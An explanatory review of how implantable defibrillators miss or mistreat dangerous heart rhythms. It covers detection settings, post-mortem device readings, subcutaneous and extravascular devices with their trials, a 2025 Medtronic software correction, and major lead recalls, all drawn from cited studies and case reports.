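Testing during the implant operation would not have identified these patients. Doctors had tested eight of the ten devices by causing VF, and all eight detected it within a second of the expected time, using the same settings that later failed. VF varies too much within one person for a single successful test to be strong evidence that the device will detect later episodes. *Cardiac arrhythmia spot light* reports that guidelines now advise against routine testing in most patients because large trials found no benefit and a small risk of harm.

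### How often it happens

At the two centres that tracked all deaths among their ICD patients, Thøgersen and colleagues counted 47 deaths, nine of them sudden. Undetected VF caused five of the sudden deaths, or 11% of all deaths. They also cite a post-mortem series in which similar failures accounted for 6% of deaths in ICD patients. That series covered every sudden death in one county over three years, and failure to sense VF was the most common cause of sudden death in ICD patients. *Cardiac arrhythmia spot light*, which shares an author with the series, adds that nearly all the devices involved had long detection times.

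*When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, a review of missed arrhythmias, describes six people who died unexpectedly without the shocks they needed. Doctors at Barts Heart Centre in London came across the cases while looking at data that devices had transmitted after death. The doctors programmed shocks from 200 bpm, and had good reason to think this was safe because a 2020 review found no undetected VT or VF in 849 patients followed for about 20 months. They went on using these settings for more than 4,000 patients.

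The two findings are compatible. With zero events in 849 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 280, by the usual 95% limit. Six deaths among 4,000 patients is a rate of about one in 670, which is a minimum because the doctors had data from only 21 patients who had died.

A later analysis of an older trial found a similar rate. MADIT-CRT gave 1,820 people with weak hearts either an ICD or an ICD that also coordinates the two ventricles. *Sudden Unexpected Death in Patients With Implanted Cardiac Defibrillators* (Goldstein, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the trial's 39 sudden deaths. Device readings taken after death were available for 24 of them, and six of those devices had performed inadequately. Four had failed to detect VF that was slow or produced small signals. The other two had started the fatal arrhythmia with an inappropriate shock. The Barts review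 attributes those two deaths to pacing instead, but in both accounts the cause was something other than the device missing a rhythm that began by itself.

So the figure for missed VF is 4 of 24, not 6. If the sudden deaths whose devices were not read were similar, the trial would have had six or seven deaths with missed VF, or about one for every 280 patients. However, another 13 of the devices had recorded no fast rhythm. Those patients may have died of something else, or their devices may have missed VF entirely and stored nothing.

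*Postmortem Interrogation of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Paratz, Block and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 15 years of forensic investigations in the Australian state of Victoria. It covered 260 devices, including 56 defibrillators, and found untreated ventricular arrhythmias in 13 patients.

| Series | Defibrillators read | Untreated VT or VF | Which deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thøgersen and colleagues, two centres | 8 | 5 | Sudden deaths at both centres |
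| Goldstein and colleagues | 24 | 4 | Sudden deaths in a trial |
| Paratz and colleagues | 56 | 13 | Sudden or unexplained deaths under forensic investigation |
| Barts | 21 | 6 | Deaths found through transmitted data |

These shares range from 17% to 63%, but only of investigated deaths, and most people with an ICD do not die suddenly. The Victorian figure also overstates failures in working devices because, according to the Barts review, some of the 13 patients had faulty leads and four had received at least one shock.

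*Postmortem interrogation of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Dittrich, Heukamp and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower figure from a less selective series. The team read all 285 devices that forensic doctors in Cologne removed at autopsy between 2016 and 2025, and found a dysfunction that might have led to death in six cases, or 2%. Most of the devices were pacemakers, but even if all six were among the 71 defibrillators, the share would be only 8%. The figure may leave out working devices whose settings made them miss VF, since "dysfunction" usually means a fault.

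Reports to the US Food and Drug Administration suggest that the problem is growing. Hauser and colleagues searched the agency's public database of device incidents for untreated VT or VF in normally functioning ICDs. *When ICDs Do Not Deliver* found that these reports rose faster than the number of implants from 2019 to 2023. The spread of restrictive settings could explain the rise, but doctors may also have become more likely to recognise and report such cases after Thøgersen and colleagues published theirs. Many reports also lacked the recordings needed to establish why the device gave no treatment.

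The same database has given a doubtful picture before. When Hauser's group also used it to compare inappropriate shocks, a disproportionate number of reports concerned defibrillators with electrodes outside the heart. Yet *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us* (Monkhouse, Lambiase and Ahsan, 2025) points out that trials and registries have suggested the two types can have similar overall rates of such shocks. A rise in reports is a good reason to look for a problem, but it cannot establish how common the problem is.

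### VF as a result of dying

A recording of untreated VF in a dead person's device does not prove that a shock would have saved them. The heart can go into VF after it has stopped pumping, for instance in someone dying of organ failure, and a shock would then not help. The Barts review suggests checking the device's records of heart rate and movement, which may show whether the patient collapsed before or after the arrhythmia began.

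This objection applies to some extent to the forensic series, which include people who died of many causes. It applies much less to the ten patients described by Thøgersen and colleagues. Five of them survived once they got a shock, and one of these recovered completely. Doctors found no other cause for the arrest in any of the five, or in three of those who died.

### Whether the restrictive settings are to blame

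Thøgersen and colleagues also give the main counterevidence. Trials and other studies had assigned 6,414 patients to higher rate limits or longer waits, and reported no deaths from untreated VT or VF. By the same statistical rule as before, that would put the risk of such a death below about one in 2,100. PREPARE found no increase in untreated sustained arrhythmias, according to *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions*. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 bpm. The researchers attributed no deaths to the settings.

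But a researcher can attribute a death to missed VF only if someone has read the device's stored data, and even in trials this often doesn't happen. Nobody published the four missed VFs in MADIT-CRT as a series until 2025. The count of zero deaths in 6,414 patients may therefore be too low.

Deaths from any cause are better evidence, because they include deaths from missed VF that nobody recognised. In the three large randomised trials, they were probably somewhat less common with the restrictive settings. If those settings caused some patients to die of untreated VF, they must have prevented about as many deaths, or more, in other ways. MADIT-CRT ended before MADIT-RIT changed practice, so devices evidently missed VF under the older settings too.

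The trials did not test settings that combine one company's rate limit with another's counting rule, so they do not show that such combinations are safe. The evidence supports using the restrictive settings as they were tested in the patient's own make of device. Thøgersen and colleagues also recommend this and do not want doctors to abandon the 2015 advice. They add that the tested settings already cause so little needless treatment that raising the rate limit further would prevent little more.

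### Why tests on survivors look too good

Manufacturers and researchers usually test a detection rule on recordings from patients' devices. *When ICDs Do Not Deliver* points out that most such studies use recordings from survivors. If a device misses VF and the patient dies, the recording is likely to be buried with the device, so these studies leave out the cases in which the rule did worst.

The size of the error depends on how many misses disappear. Let s be the true sensitivity, the share of dangerous rhythms that the device recognises. Let f be the share of missed rhythms that never reach the researchers. If they receive all the recognised ones, they will measure a sensitivity of

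s / (s + (1 − s) × (1 − f)).

Suppose a device recognises 96% of dangerous rhythms and three quarters of its misses go unrecorded. The researchers then see 96 successes for every miss and report a sensitivity of 99%, although the true miss rate is about four times the one they measured. If every miss went unrecorded, they would report a sensitivity of 100% however poor the device was.

Published sensitivity figures for Medtronic's beat-shape discriminator vary. The Barts review cites 98.6% from one study of 2,235 episodes and 90% from another. The second study used signals from an atrial lead to establish which rhythms were really VT, so it may have found misses that the first could not recognise. This could explain the gap without survivor bias, but both figures could still be too high.

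A missed VF can go unrecorded even when the patient survives. Some devices store a recording only if the rhythm meets their detection rules, so a device that never detects VF may have no record of it. Stiles and colleagues are right that case reports exaggerate the danger of long waits, because those reports start from a known failure. Sensitivity figures understate the danger, because they include a missed VF only if the device stored it and someone retrieved the recording.

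### Why so few devices are read after death

Reading a dead person's device is technically easy. Paratz and colleagues managed it in 98.5% of cases, and the data directly informed the finding on cause of death in half of them. Removing and reading the device at autopsy is still not routine, although European pathologists' guidelines recommended it in 2017 for possible sudden cardiac deaths, according to *Determination of time of death by blinded post-mortem interrogation*.

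Morgan, Betemariam and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring postmortem practices for cardiac device interrogation in the UK*, sent questions to 173 National Health Service trusts. All 75 that replied and had a mortuary on site had a department able to read the devices, but only 15 routinely read them after a death. Three of those 15 said they put the findings in the medical record, and two said they told the medical team. A typical mortuary handled about 2,400 deaths a year, of which roughly 5%, or about 120, were in people with a cardiac device.

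American practice was no better in an older survey. MDedge reports that Chicago morticians removed about 370 devices a year before cremation, but only 4% of the morticians had ever returned one to its manufacturer.

Devices often go unread after death partly because nobody is required to read them. The UK health service has no billing code for the work, and a specialist has to leave the clinic and go to the mortuary. Delay can also destroy evidence, because a device has limited memory and may overwrite the fatal episode with later noise. Cutting the lead during removal creates more noise. The Barts review therefore recommends reading every device within 24 to 48 hours, remotely if possible. In Britain, hospital staff often visit the mortuary anyway to switch off a defibrillator's shocks, so reading its memory on the same visit should add little work, but reading every pacemaker as well would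 add much more.

### VF Therapy Assurance, a second check on weak signals

Abbott's newer devices have a feature called VF Therapy Assurance that responds to undersensing. *Novel ventricular tachyarrhythmia detection enhancement detects undertreated life-threatening arrhythmias* (Wilkoff, Sterns and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. An ICD normally counts beats from a signal near the tip of the lead. VF Therapy Assurance also monitors a second signal, measured between the generator and the shock coil. Abbott already used this second signal to withhold shocks when noise appeared only at the tip.

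The feature looks for a run of beats smaller than 0.6 mV on the second signal, or a gap of more than two seconds. Either suggests that the device may be missing beats. It checks for them at four points:

- when the device has counted enough fast beats to start treatment;
- when 45 intervals have passed in a suspected episode without the device reaching its count;
- when the device detects the rhythm again after a treatment;
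- when a new suspected episode begins within 15 intervals of the last one.

If the check finds weak signals, the device becomes much easier to trigger until the episode ends. It adds 100 ms to its slowest treated interval, up to a maximum of 400 ms, and merges its rate zones into one. It requires seven slow intervals instead of five to declare the episode over, and it goes straight to a shock, with at most a burst of pacing while it charges. In the 66-year-old man's device, this would have lowered the rate limit from 190 to 150 bpm. The 332 ms interval could not have ended the episode if the second signal was weak enough to trigger the check.

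Wilkoff and colleagues estimated the effect using 564,353 recordings from 20,000 randomly chosen devices that had stored a fast rhythm. They simulated each device's response with and without the feature. Three doctors then reviewed every recording in which the feature added a shock or brought one forward by at least 30 seconds.

| Result of the simulation | Recordings | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Feature added a shock or brought it forward | 105 | 67 |
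| Correctly, for VT or VF | 86 | 53 (0.27%) |
| Wrongly, for another rhythm or noise | 19 | 14 (0.07%) |

Some of the 86 correct shocks were for a VT that pacing might have ended or that stopped by itself. In 38 devices, the feature added a shock that the patient clearly needed and would otherwise not have received, while in 14 it added wrong shocks. The feature would be worthwhile even if a missed shock were no worse than a needless one, and a missed shock is far worse. Lowering the rate limit for everyone would cause many more needless treatments, because it would also affect patients whose devices were not missing beats.

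Better programming could further reduce the number of wrong shocks. Ten of the 19 were for supraventricular rhythms. These ten came from six devices, and in five of them doctors had switched off a discriminator that might have prevented the shocks.

Abbott paid for the study and employed several of its authors. The simulation stopped at the shock, so it does not show whether the shock would have worked. It also used stored recordings, which leave out any VF that a device missed too completely to record. The feature might therefore save more people than the figures indicate, but the study cannot show this.

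Case reports show that VF Therapy Assurance can work in patients. *A Case of VF Misclassification Corrected by VF Therapy Assurance* (Matsumoto, Shimeno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 58-year-old woman in Osaka whose device had mistaken atrial fibrillation for VF. To avoid a needless shock, her doctors set the device to end an episode after three slow intervals instead of five. When she later had real VF, the first shock failed, the signal weakened, and the device classified the episode as over. The feature then detected the weak signals, and a second shock saved her.

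The doctors replayed the recording with the feature switched off and found that the device would have treated the episode as over, even with the original setting of five slow intervals. By the time of the second shock, it would have counted only six of the 30 fast intervals it needed to detect VF again. They concluded that she would probably have died without the feature. Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals*, report another rescue in Japan and warn that longer waits and higher limits may make undersensing of VF more likely.

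Only Abbott offers the feature, and it acts only when the second signal is weak or absent. It would not help a patient like the 62-year-old man if the device sensed each beat of a VT clearly but the rate stayed below the limit. The remedy for such patients is still a lower rate limit, which causes more needless treatment.

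## Defibrillators with electrodes outside the heart

An ordinary ICD lead can block the vein it runs through, pierce the heart wall or carry an infection into the bloodstream, and some leads eventually break. Removing an old lead is also risky. *Subcutaneous Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shock* (Ip, 2017) describes a 66-year-old woman whose lead failed after nine years, causing electrical noise that set off several inappropriate shocks. When her doctors operated on the lead, they found the vein blocked. She chose to get a device with no lead in the heart rather than have the old lead removed.

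That device was a subcutaneous ICD, made by Boston Scientific. Its lead lies under the skin beside the breastbone, outside the ribs. A shock from there needs more energy, so the generator is larger. The device also cannot deliver antitachycardia pacing. Medtronic's later extravascular ICD was designed to avoid these drawbacks while still keeping the lead out of the veins. Its lead lies behind the breastbone, close enough to the heart for pacing and for shocks of ordinary strength. US regulators approved it in October 2023, according to the FDA's *Aurora EV-ICD System*. Neither device suits patients who need regular pacing for a slow heartbeat.

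### How distance changes the signal

A lead inside the ventricle records a large spike for each beat and little else. Electrodes under the skin record a signal closer to an ordinary heart tracing, which also shows the T-wave and the P-wave, a small signal from the atria. *Pitfalls of the S-ICD therapy* explains that this makes it harder for the device to tell heartbeats from other waves. Exercise can change the shape of the spike and the T-wave, and the chest muscles add their own signals.

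*Inappropriate shock caused by P wave oversensing in an entirely subcutaneous ICD* (Mulder, Maass and Blaauw, 2018) describes a 28-year-old woman with enlarged atria who cycled home, became breathless, and then felt a bang and a burning pain behind her breastbone. Her device had shocked her because it counted P-waves as well as ventricular beats, and the total passed its rate limit. Her doctors chose a different pair of sensing electrodes and turned on a filter. In an exercise test, the device then counted correctly up to 130 bpm.

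### PRAETORIAN and ATLAS

The PRAETORIAN trial compared subcutaneous with conventional ICDs in 849 patients at 39 hospitals in Europe and the United States. Boston Scientific paid for it. The investigators assigned the devices at random and prescribed similar settings for both, with treatment starting at about 180 bpm. Over a median of four years, 68 patients in each group had an inappropriate shock or a complication.

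Olde Nordkamp, Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues (2024), in *Inappropriate Therapy and Shock Rates*, report that 41 patients in the subcutaneous group and 29 in the conventional group received an inappropriate shock, a difference that chance could explain (hazard ratio 1.43, 95% interval 0.89 to 2.3). When inappropriate pacing was also counted, the total was 42 patients in each group. The two kinds of device therefore misclassified the rhythm in the same number of patients, but the conventional one could use painless pacing before resorting to a shock.

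The causes were almost opposite.

| Cause of inappropriate treatment | Subcutaneous group, 81 episodes | Conventional group, 89 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Supraventricular rhythm | 25 | 83 |
| Miscounted heart signals, mostly T-waves | 40 | 6 |
| Signals from outside the heart | 17 | 0 |

One subcutaneous episode had two causes. Four of the six miscounts in the conventional group came from a patient who had switched to a subcutaneous device, so the total overstates the problem with conventional leads. The other two came from a lead that had moved.

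These causes need different remedies. Raising the rate limit to 200 bpm prevents many inappropriate treatments in conventional devices, because the heart really is beating at 180 or 190. But a subcutaneous device that counts every T-wave doubles the rate, so it measures a pulse of 110 as 220, above even the raised limit. Among patients with inappropriate shocks, 55% in the conventional group had an episode with a measured rate below 200 bpm, compared with 32% in the subcutaneous group. After a first inappropriate shock, doctors mostly reprogrammed the device in the subcutaneous group and mostly changed medication in the conventional group.

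The trial also provides a rough estimate of how often an inappropriate shock causes a dangerous rhythm. Of 254 such shocks in the two groups, eight (3%) set off a ventricular arrhythmia, as did two bursts of inappropriate pacing. Seven of these ten arrhythmias stopped by themselves. All ten occurred in only six patients, so the true rate could be quite different.

Appropriate shocks were also more common in the subcutaneous group, where 83 patients received at least one, compared with 57 in the conventional group. This is probably partly because the subcutaneous device has to shock a VT that pacing might have ended. Healio's *Shock efficacy comparable between subcutaneous, transvenous ICDs* (2021) reports that the two devices' shocks were similarly effective. The subcutaneous group had 83 deaths and the conventional group had 68, which is not a clear difference (hazard ratio 1.23, 0.89 to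 1.70).

ATLAS, a Canadian-led trial also funded by Boston Scientific, assigned 503 mostly younger patients to either a subcutaneous or a conventional defibrillator. Healey, Krahn and colleagues reported in *Perioperative Safety and Early Patient and Device Outcomes* that 0.4% of the subcutaneous group and 4.8% of the conventional group had major lead complications around the time of the operation. The subcutaneous implant hurt more at first, with an average pain score of 4.2 out of 10 on the day of surgery, compared with 2.9 for the conventional implant.

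Neither trial was large enough to settle whether the subcutaneous device causes more inappropriate shocks, so the investigators pooled them. McIntyre (2025) reported that 2.5% of patients with the subcutaneous device and 1.5% of those with a conventional one had a first inappropriate shock each year. The hazard ratio was 1.61, with an interval from 1.06 to 2.45, according to *Subcutaneous versus transvenous implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*, a 2026 review. With the subcutaneous device, shocks for miscounted heart signals were about 15 times as common, and shocks for interference or muscle signals about eight times as common, but shocks for atrial arrhythmias were only about a third as common. The first two ratios are very imprecise because those kinds of shocks were rare with conventional leads.

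### What patients gain in exchange

The main benefit takes years to appear because leads fail with age. In *Device-Related Complications in Transvenous Versus Subcutaneous Defibrillator Therapy During Long-Term Follow-Up* (2025), Olde Nordkamp, de Veld and colleagues extended PRAETORIAN and estimated the share of patients with each complication after eight years.

| Complication within eight years | Subcutaneous | Conventional |
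|---|---|---|
| Related to the lead | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| Major (needing an invasive procedure) | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Any | 8.0% | 11.6% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. If the pooled rates of inappropriate shock stayed constant for eight years, about 18% of subcutaneous patients and 11% of conventional patients would have at least one. So for every 100 patients given the subcutaneous device instead of the conventional one, about six fewer would have a lead complication and about seven more would have an inappropriate shock. This is only a rough comparison, because first inappropriate shocks become less common after the first year and newer devices have better filters. Many patients would still accept the extra risk of an inappropriate shock, since a lead complication often means another operation.

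However, the count of complications leaves out routine battery changes, which 46% of the subcutaneous group and 9% of the conventional group needed, so the subcutaneous group had more operations overall. Subcutaneous leads can also break. *The Subcutaneous Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator* describes a 2020 warning from Boston Scientific about 27 fractures in one model.

### Filters for T-waves

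According to *Evolution of extravascular implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy for ventricular arrhythmias*, 13.1% of patients in an early trial of the subcutaneous device had an inappropriate shock within a year. Boston Scientific responded with a filter called SMART Pass. It weakens the parts of the signal below about nine cycles per second, which shrinks the slow, rounded T-wave much more than the quick spike of a ventricular beat. In a study of 1,984 patients cited by *A Contemporary Review of Subcutaneous and Extravascular Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, the filter cut the risk of an inappropriate shock by more than half.

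The filter can also switch itself off. According to *Long‐term safety and efficacy of subcutaneous implantable cardioverter‐defibrillator*, this often happens when the heartbeat stays slow or the signal is small. It is probably designed this way because filtering a faint signal further could hide VF. Deactivation therefore lowers the risk of a missed shock but leads to more needless ones. Olde Nordkamp and colleagues cite a report that the filter switches off in 9% of patients, who then have a higher risk of inappropriate treatment.

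In UNTOUCHED, a later study in which most devices had the filter, only 3.1% of patients had an inappropriate shock in the first year. The filter alone doesn't explain this low figure, because the study also used a rate limit of 200 bpm and enrolled only primary-prevention patients.

PRAETORIAN provides little evidence about current devices, because only 11% of its subcutaneous patients started with a device that offered the SMART Pass filter. Of the 41 subcutaneous patients who received an inappropriate shock, 17 had no access to the filter and were shocked because of T-waves. In the best case, the filter would have prevented the shocks in all 17, and the subcutaneous group would have had fewer patients with inappropriate shocks than the conventional group. But in the pooled analysis, the subcutaneous device still did worse, even though 77% of subcutaneous patients had software to reduce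 such shocks switched on at some point.

### The lead behind the breastbone

The extravascular lead is closer to the heart but also close to the right atrium, so P-waves are the main problem. In the pivotal trial for the device's approval, doctors successfully implanted it in 299 patients. MassDevice reported an interim result in 2023 that 10.2% had an inappropriate shock within a year. The final figures were 9.8% at one year and 17.5% at three years (Friedman, Murgatroyd and colleagues, 2024, *Performance and Safety of the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through Long-Term Follow-Up*). P-waves caused 69 of the 135 inappropriate shock episodes, and muscle signals caused another 35.

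Over the whole trial, 46 patients received an inappropriate shock, while 24 received any appropriate treatment, including pacing. Shocks ended all 27 separate episodes of VT or VF in which the device delivered them. The trial, which Medtronic funded, had no comparison group, so it cannot show how the same patients would have fared with another device.

Medtronic then added an algorithm called Smart Sense, which looks for alternating tall and short signals. A tall spike followed by a short one suggests a ventricular beat and a P-wave, not two ventricular beats. When researchers replayed the trial's recordings with Smart Sense, the rate of inappropriate shocks fell by 29%, and the device still detected the dangerous rhythms.

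*Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* reports newer registry data on 706 patients whose devices had the algorithm. Within a year, 7.1% had an inappropriate shock, 28% fewer than in the pivotal trial. But the share of patients with inappropriate shocks caused by P-waves fell only from 3.4% to 2.8%, which accounts for 0.6 of the total drop of 2.7 percentage points. Most of the improvement probably came from something else, such as better lead placement or different patients. Signals from outside the heart had become the leading cause of inappropriate shocks, which were still slightly more common than appropriate ones, received by 5.9% of patients.

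Doctors can also position the lead so that it picks up smaller P-waves. *CT-guided lead placement prevents P-wave oversensing in extravascular ICD* describes two Italian centres that use CT scans to plan a position as far as possible from the right atrium. A good signal during the operation does not rule out later oversensing, though. Breitenstein (2025), in *P-wave oversensing during atrial tachycardia in patients with an extravascular ICD*, reports two patients whose devices did not count P-waves in normal rhythm but later did during a fast atrial rhythm, which had made the P-waves larger and changed their shape.

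### The October 2025 correction

In October 2025, Medtronic warned doctors that the extravascular device could deliver a needed shock late. The fault was in how the device adjusts its sensitivity after each beat. Medtronic's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2025) describes three plateaus, each with a lower threshold than the last. The table shows the usual settings and the thresholds they produce for a beat 3 mV high, about the average in the registry, with a programmed floor of 0.15 mV.

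| Plateau | Threshold | For a 3 mV beat | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 360 ms | 53% of the last beat | 1.6 mV | Ignore T-waves |
| Second, 1,500 ms | 25% of the last beat | 0.75 mV | Ignore P-waves and muscle signals |
| Third, until the next beat | Programmed floor | 0.15 mV | Detect faint VF |

Suppose the heart is in VF and a 3 mV signal is followed by several of only 1 mV. The device misses the weaker signals at first, because the threshold is 1.6 mV. After 360 ms the threshold drops to 0.75 mV, and the device starts to sense them. So the high first plateau normally delays sensing by a fraction of a second.

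The fault removed this recovery. To set the plateaus, the device measures the height of each beat for 128.75 ms after sensing it. The delay arose as follows:

1. The device detects VT or VF and charges its capacitors while it continues to sense.
2. It senses a beat and starts to measure its height.
3. Charging ends before the measurement does. The interruption suspends the adjustment of sensitivity, and the threshold stays at 53% of the last beat.
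4. The signals that follow are smaller than this, so the device doesn't sense them.
5. A non-committed shock needs sensed beats, both to confirm that the fast rhythm is still present and to time the shock. The device finds none and holds its charge.
6. Eventually a signal exceeds the frozen threshold. Sensitivity returns to normal, and the device can fire.

The fault did not affect committed shocks, which do not depend on confirmation in step 5. It did affect all shocks in the VT zones and the first shock in the VF zone. The first shock matters most. In the registry, shocks ended 61 separate VT or VF episodes, and a single shock was enough in 57 of them.

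The high first plateau of the sensing threshold and the last check before firing both protect against needless shocks, but together they caused the device to withhold a necessary one. The device would have sensed the small signals if the threshold had been low, and it would have fired even without sensing them if the shock had been committed.

By 2 October 2025, Medtronic knew of six delays, lasting 2 to 17 seconds, among about 4,900 implanted devices (0.12%). It had no reports of death or permanent harm. If the Dutch figures for people without ICDs apply, a 17-second delay would lower the chance of survival by a little under 2% in relative terms. But the freeze ends only when a large enough signal arrives, so a longer delay seems possible.

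The freeze may have been common, although Medtronic calls the sequence of events rare. In VF with a sensed beat every 200 ms, the device is measuring a beat about 64% of the time, so charging would often end during a measurement. Usually the next beat would be tall enough to restore normal sensing at once, and nobody would notice. The sudden drop in signal is probably the rare part.

The 0.12% figure also understates the risk per shock, because most of the 4,900 devices had probably never needed to treat VF outside a test. Five of the six delays happened during tests in which doctors caused VF on purpose. Doctors tested 91% of patients in the registry, and if they tested the same share elsewhere, there was one delay in roughly 900 tests. Routine tests are less favoured now for conventional leads, but these tests exposed a fault while a medical team was present to rescue the patient.

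Medtronic corrected the software in new devices and released an update for those already implanted. The update requires a clinic visit, so the company asked doctors to bring every patient in within three to six months. It advised against replacing any device. Updated devices remain on the company's public list of affected serial numbers, so a doctor has to check a version number to see whether a patient's device has the update. ItsRecalled's *Medtronic, Inc. recalls Aurora EV-ICD and Clinical EV-ICD*, a copy of the US regulator's record, lists the correction as Class II, which means the chance of serious harm is remote.

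Some patients had to wait for the repair. In a letter dated 29 October 2025, Medtronic told doctors in Malaysia to continue normal care until regulators approved the update for implanted devices.

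## The Sprint Fidelis, Riata and Reliance lead failures

Medtronic could repair its extravascular defibrillator with a software update. A defective lead is harder to deal with, because scar tissue binds it to the vein and the heart within a few years, and removing it can kill the patient. Three manufacturers have had large recalls of conventional leads.

| Lead | Recall | Number | Defect | Effect |
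|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medtronic Sprint Fidelis | October 2007 | about 268,000 implanted | Wires break | The device counts electrical noise as VF |
| St. Jude Riata and Riata ST | November 2011 | about 227,000 sold | Wires wear through their insulation | A shock can short-circuit before it reaches the heart |
| Boston Scientific Reliance with coated coils | July 2025 | about 354,000 still in use | Calcium covers the shock coil | The shock is too weak |

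Medtronic withdrew the Fidelis three years after its launch, and St. Jude recalled the Riata after about nine. Boston Scientific recalled the coated Reliance 23 years after its launch, by which time it had stopped making the lead. These times probably differ partly because some failures are easier to notice than others. A broken Fidelis lead often shocks someone who is awake. A calcified Reliance lead seems to work normally until the patient has VF, and if the shock then fails, the death may look like an ordinary death from heart disease.

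### Broken wires in the Sprint Fidelis

Medtronic introduced the Fidelis in 2004 as a thinner lead that would pass more easily through a vein. The wires in any lead bend with each heartbeat and each movement of the shoulder, and those in the Fidelis broke unusually often. When the broken ends touch and separate, they produce bursts of electrical spikes. The device counts these as heartbeats and mistakes them for VF. A shock doesn't mend the wire, so the noise continues and the device may fire repeatedly.

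Robert Hauser's group in Minneapolis noticed early lead fractures in its own patients and published the cases in 2007. Medtronic stopped selling the lead that October, when it knew of five deaths in which a fracture might have played a part. By 2009 it had counted 13 deaths possibly linked to the lead, four of them after attempts to remove it.

Tuohy, Ryan and Galvin (2016), in *Turning a blind eye to the far field*, cite a study in which about 2.8% of Fidelis leads failed each year, compared with 0.43% of Sprint Quattro leads, an older Medtronic model. Even so, most patients with a recalled lead never received a shock because of it. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads*, a review of published data, reports that inappropriate shocks revealed about half of the defective Fidelis and Riata leads, but only 0.7% to 3.6% of all the leads implanted failed in this way. By comparison,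 about 3% of patients in PREPARE and MADIT-RIT had an inappropriate shock in their first year even with lenient settings, mostly because of supraventricular rhythms. This comparison makes the recalled leads look somewhat better than they were, because shocks from a broken wire tend to come in clusters.

Recalls also don't reliably identify bad leads. *Remarkably high and accelerating failure rate of a widely used implantable cardioverter-defibrillator* reports that Biotronik's Linox leads had a high failure rate that rose with age, but nobody recalled them.

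### The lead integrity alert

In 2008, Medtronic released software that doctors could load into many generators already in patients. This lead integrity alert looks for signs that a wire has begun to break:

- many intervals too short to be real heartbeats, about 130 ms or less;
- repeated brief bursts of what looks like a very fast rhythm;
- a change in the lead's electrical resistance.

Any two of these trigger the alert. The generator then sounds a tone so the patient can get help before the fracture worsens. It also raises the threshold for detecting VF to 30 of 40 intervals, so a short burst of noise no longer leads to a shock.

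A longer count also delays treatment of real VF, but only in patients whose lead looks faulty. The main risk is therefore a false alarm about the lead when the patient has real VF. Software of this kind raised the count for the 41-year-old man in the series by Thøgersen and colleagues while he was in cardiac arrest.

*Impact of lead detecting algorithms on inappropriate shocks in implantable cardioverter defibrillator* covers 94 patients whose leads had failed and whose devices came from several makers. Of the 35 whose device had some kind of lead alert, three (9%) received inappropriate shocks, compared with 16 of the 59 (27%) without one. The three patients with an alert had one shock each, while the 16 without had 11 each on average, or about 176 in all.

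The study was small and used old records. Generators with an alert also tend to be newer, so some may have had better settings anyway. But it makes sense that an alert would mainly prevent repeated shocks, since a patient who is warned can have the device reprogrammed before the noise becomes continuous.

### A fracture with less than two hours' warning

An alert helps only if there is enough time between the first sign of a fracture and the first shock. Tuohy and colleagues describe a man in Dublin who, at 31, received a Medtronic ICD with a Sprint Quattro lead, a model Medtronic had not recalled. His heart had improved and he had gone back to work, but three years after he first fell ill, he died suddenly. He had seemed well half an hour earlier.

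His device had a second defence against broken wires. Like Abbott's devices, it checked a second signal, from the shock coil, and withheld treatment if only the tip of the lead showed a fast rhythm. By default it withheld treatment for at most 45 seconds, because about 88% of noise episodes are over by then. After that, it responded as if the signal were VF.

The stored data show what happened:

1. One hour and 53 minutes before his death, the lead began to produce bursts of noise lasting about a second. The alerts went off soon afterwards.
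2. The bursts grew longer, until the noise lasted more than 15 minutes.
3. The device recognised the noise, but withheld treatment for only 8 seconds. Another function, meant to spot T-waves, had priority and interrupted the noise check.
4. The device fired at full energy. The third shock put him into real VF.
5. Three more shocks failed to stop it. Six was the programmed maximum, so the device gave no further treatment.

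Medtronic had not foreseen the interaction between the two functions. From mid-2013 it fixed the problem with an update installed at routine checks, but this patient had missed his six-month appointment and never returned to the device clinic. The update would probably not have saved him, because the noise would have outlasted the 45-second limit as well.

Without a time limit, the device might never have fired. Doctors could switch the limit off, and St. Jude's equivalent function had none by default. The limit exists in case the noise check is wrong and the patient really is in VF. But real VF should also appear on the second signal, and the device would then stop classifying the rhythm as noise, so a longer limit is less dangerous than it sounds. Tuohy and colleagues suggest that the device measure the lead's resistance when the limit expires. If the resistance has jumped, the wire is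 almost certainly broken, and the device should keep withholding shocks and sound a much louder alarm.

### Short circuits in the Riata

The wires in a Riata lead could move slightly inside its silicone body and wear through it from within. In some patients they came out of the side of the lead, where doctors could see them on an X-ray. *Defibrillation failure with an electrical short circuit caused by internal insulation breach* (Tsurugi, Koyama and colleagues, 2021) cites studies that found this in 19% to 28% of Riata and Riata ST leads.

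An exposed wire often still works because it has its own thin coating. A short circuit inside the lead is more dangerous. Many leads have two shock coils, one in the ventricle and one in the large vein above the heart, and the wire that feeds the lower coil runs underneath the upper one. If the insulation between that wire and the upper coil wears through, the current from a shock can jump across and bypass the heart. Hauser's group later searched US incident reports and attributed 22 deaths to failures of Riata leads, typically from short circuits.

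St. Jude's next leads had a tougher outer layer, and the share with exposed wires fell below 1%. But the new layer did not extend under the upper coil, so the leads could still short-circuit there. Tsurugi and colleagues describe a 44-year-old woman in Japan with one of these leads, a Riata ST Optim implanted in 2008. It worked well for years, delivering 35-joule shocks that ended about a dozen dangerous episodes.

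One night in September 2019, her family heard her moaning and breathing abnormally. Her device had detected VF correctly and charged to 35 joules. As the shock began, the resistance was below 20 ohms, which indicates a short circuit. The generator's protection against excessive current then cut the shock off. The device tried six times and delivered 0.0 joules each time. She could not be resuscitated.

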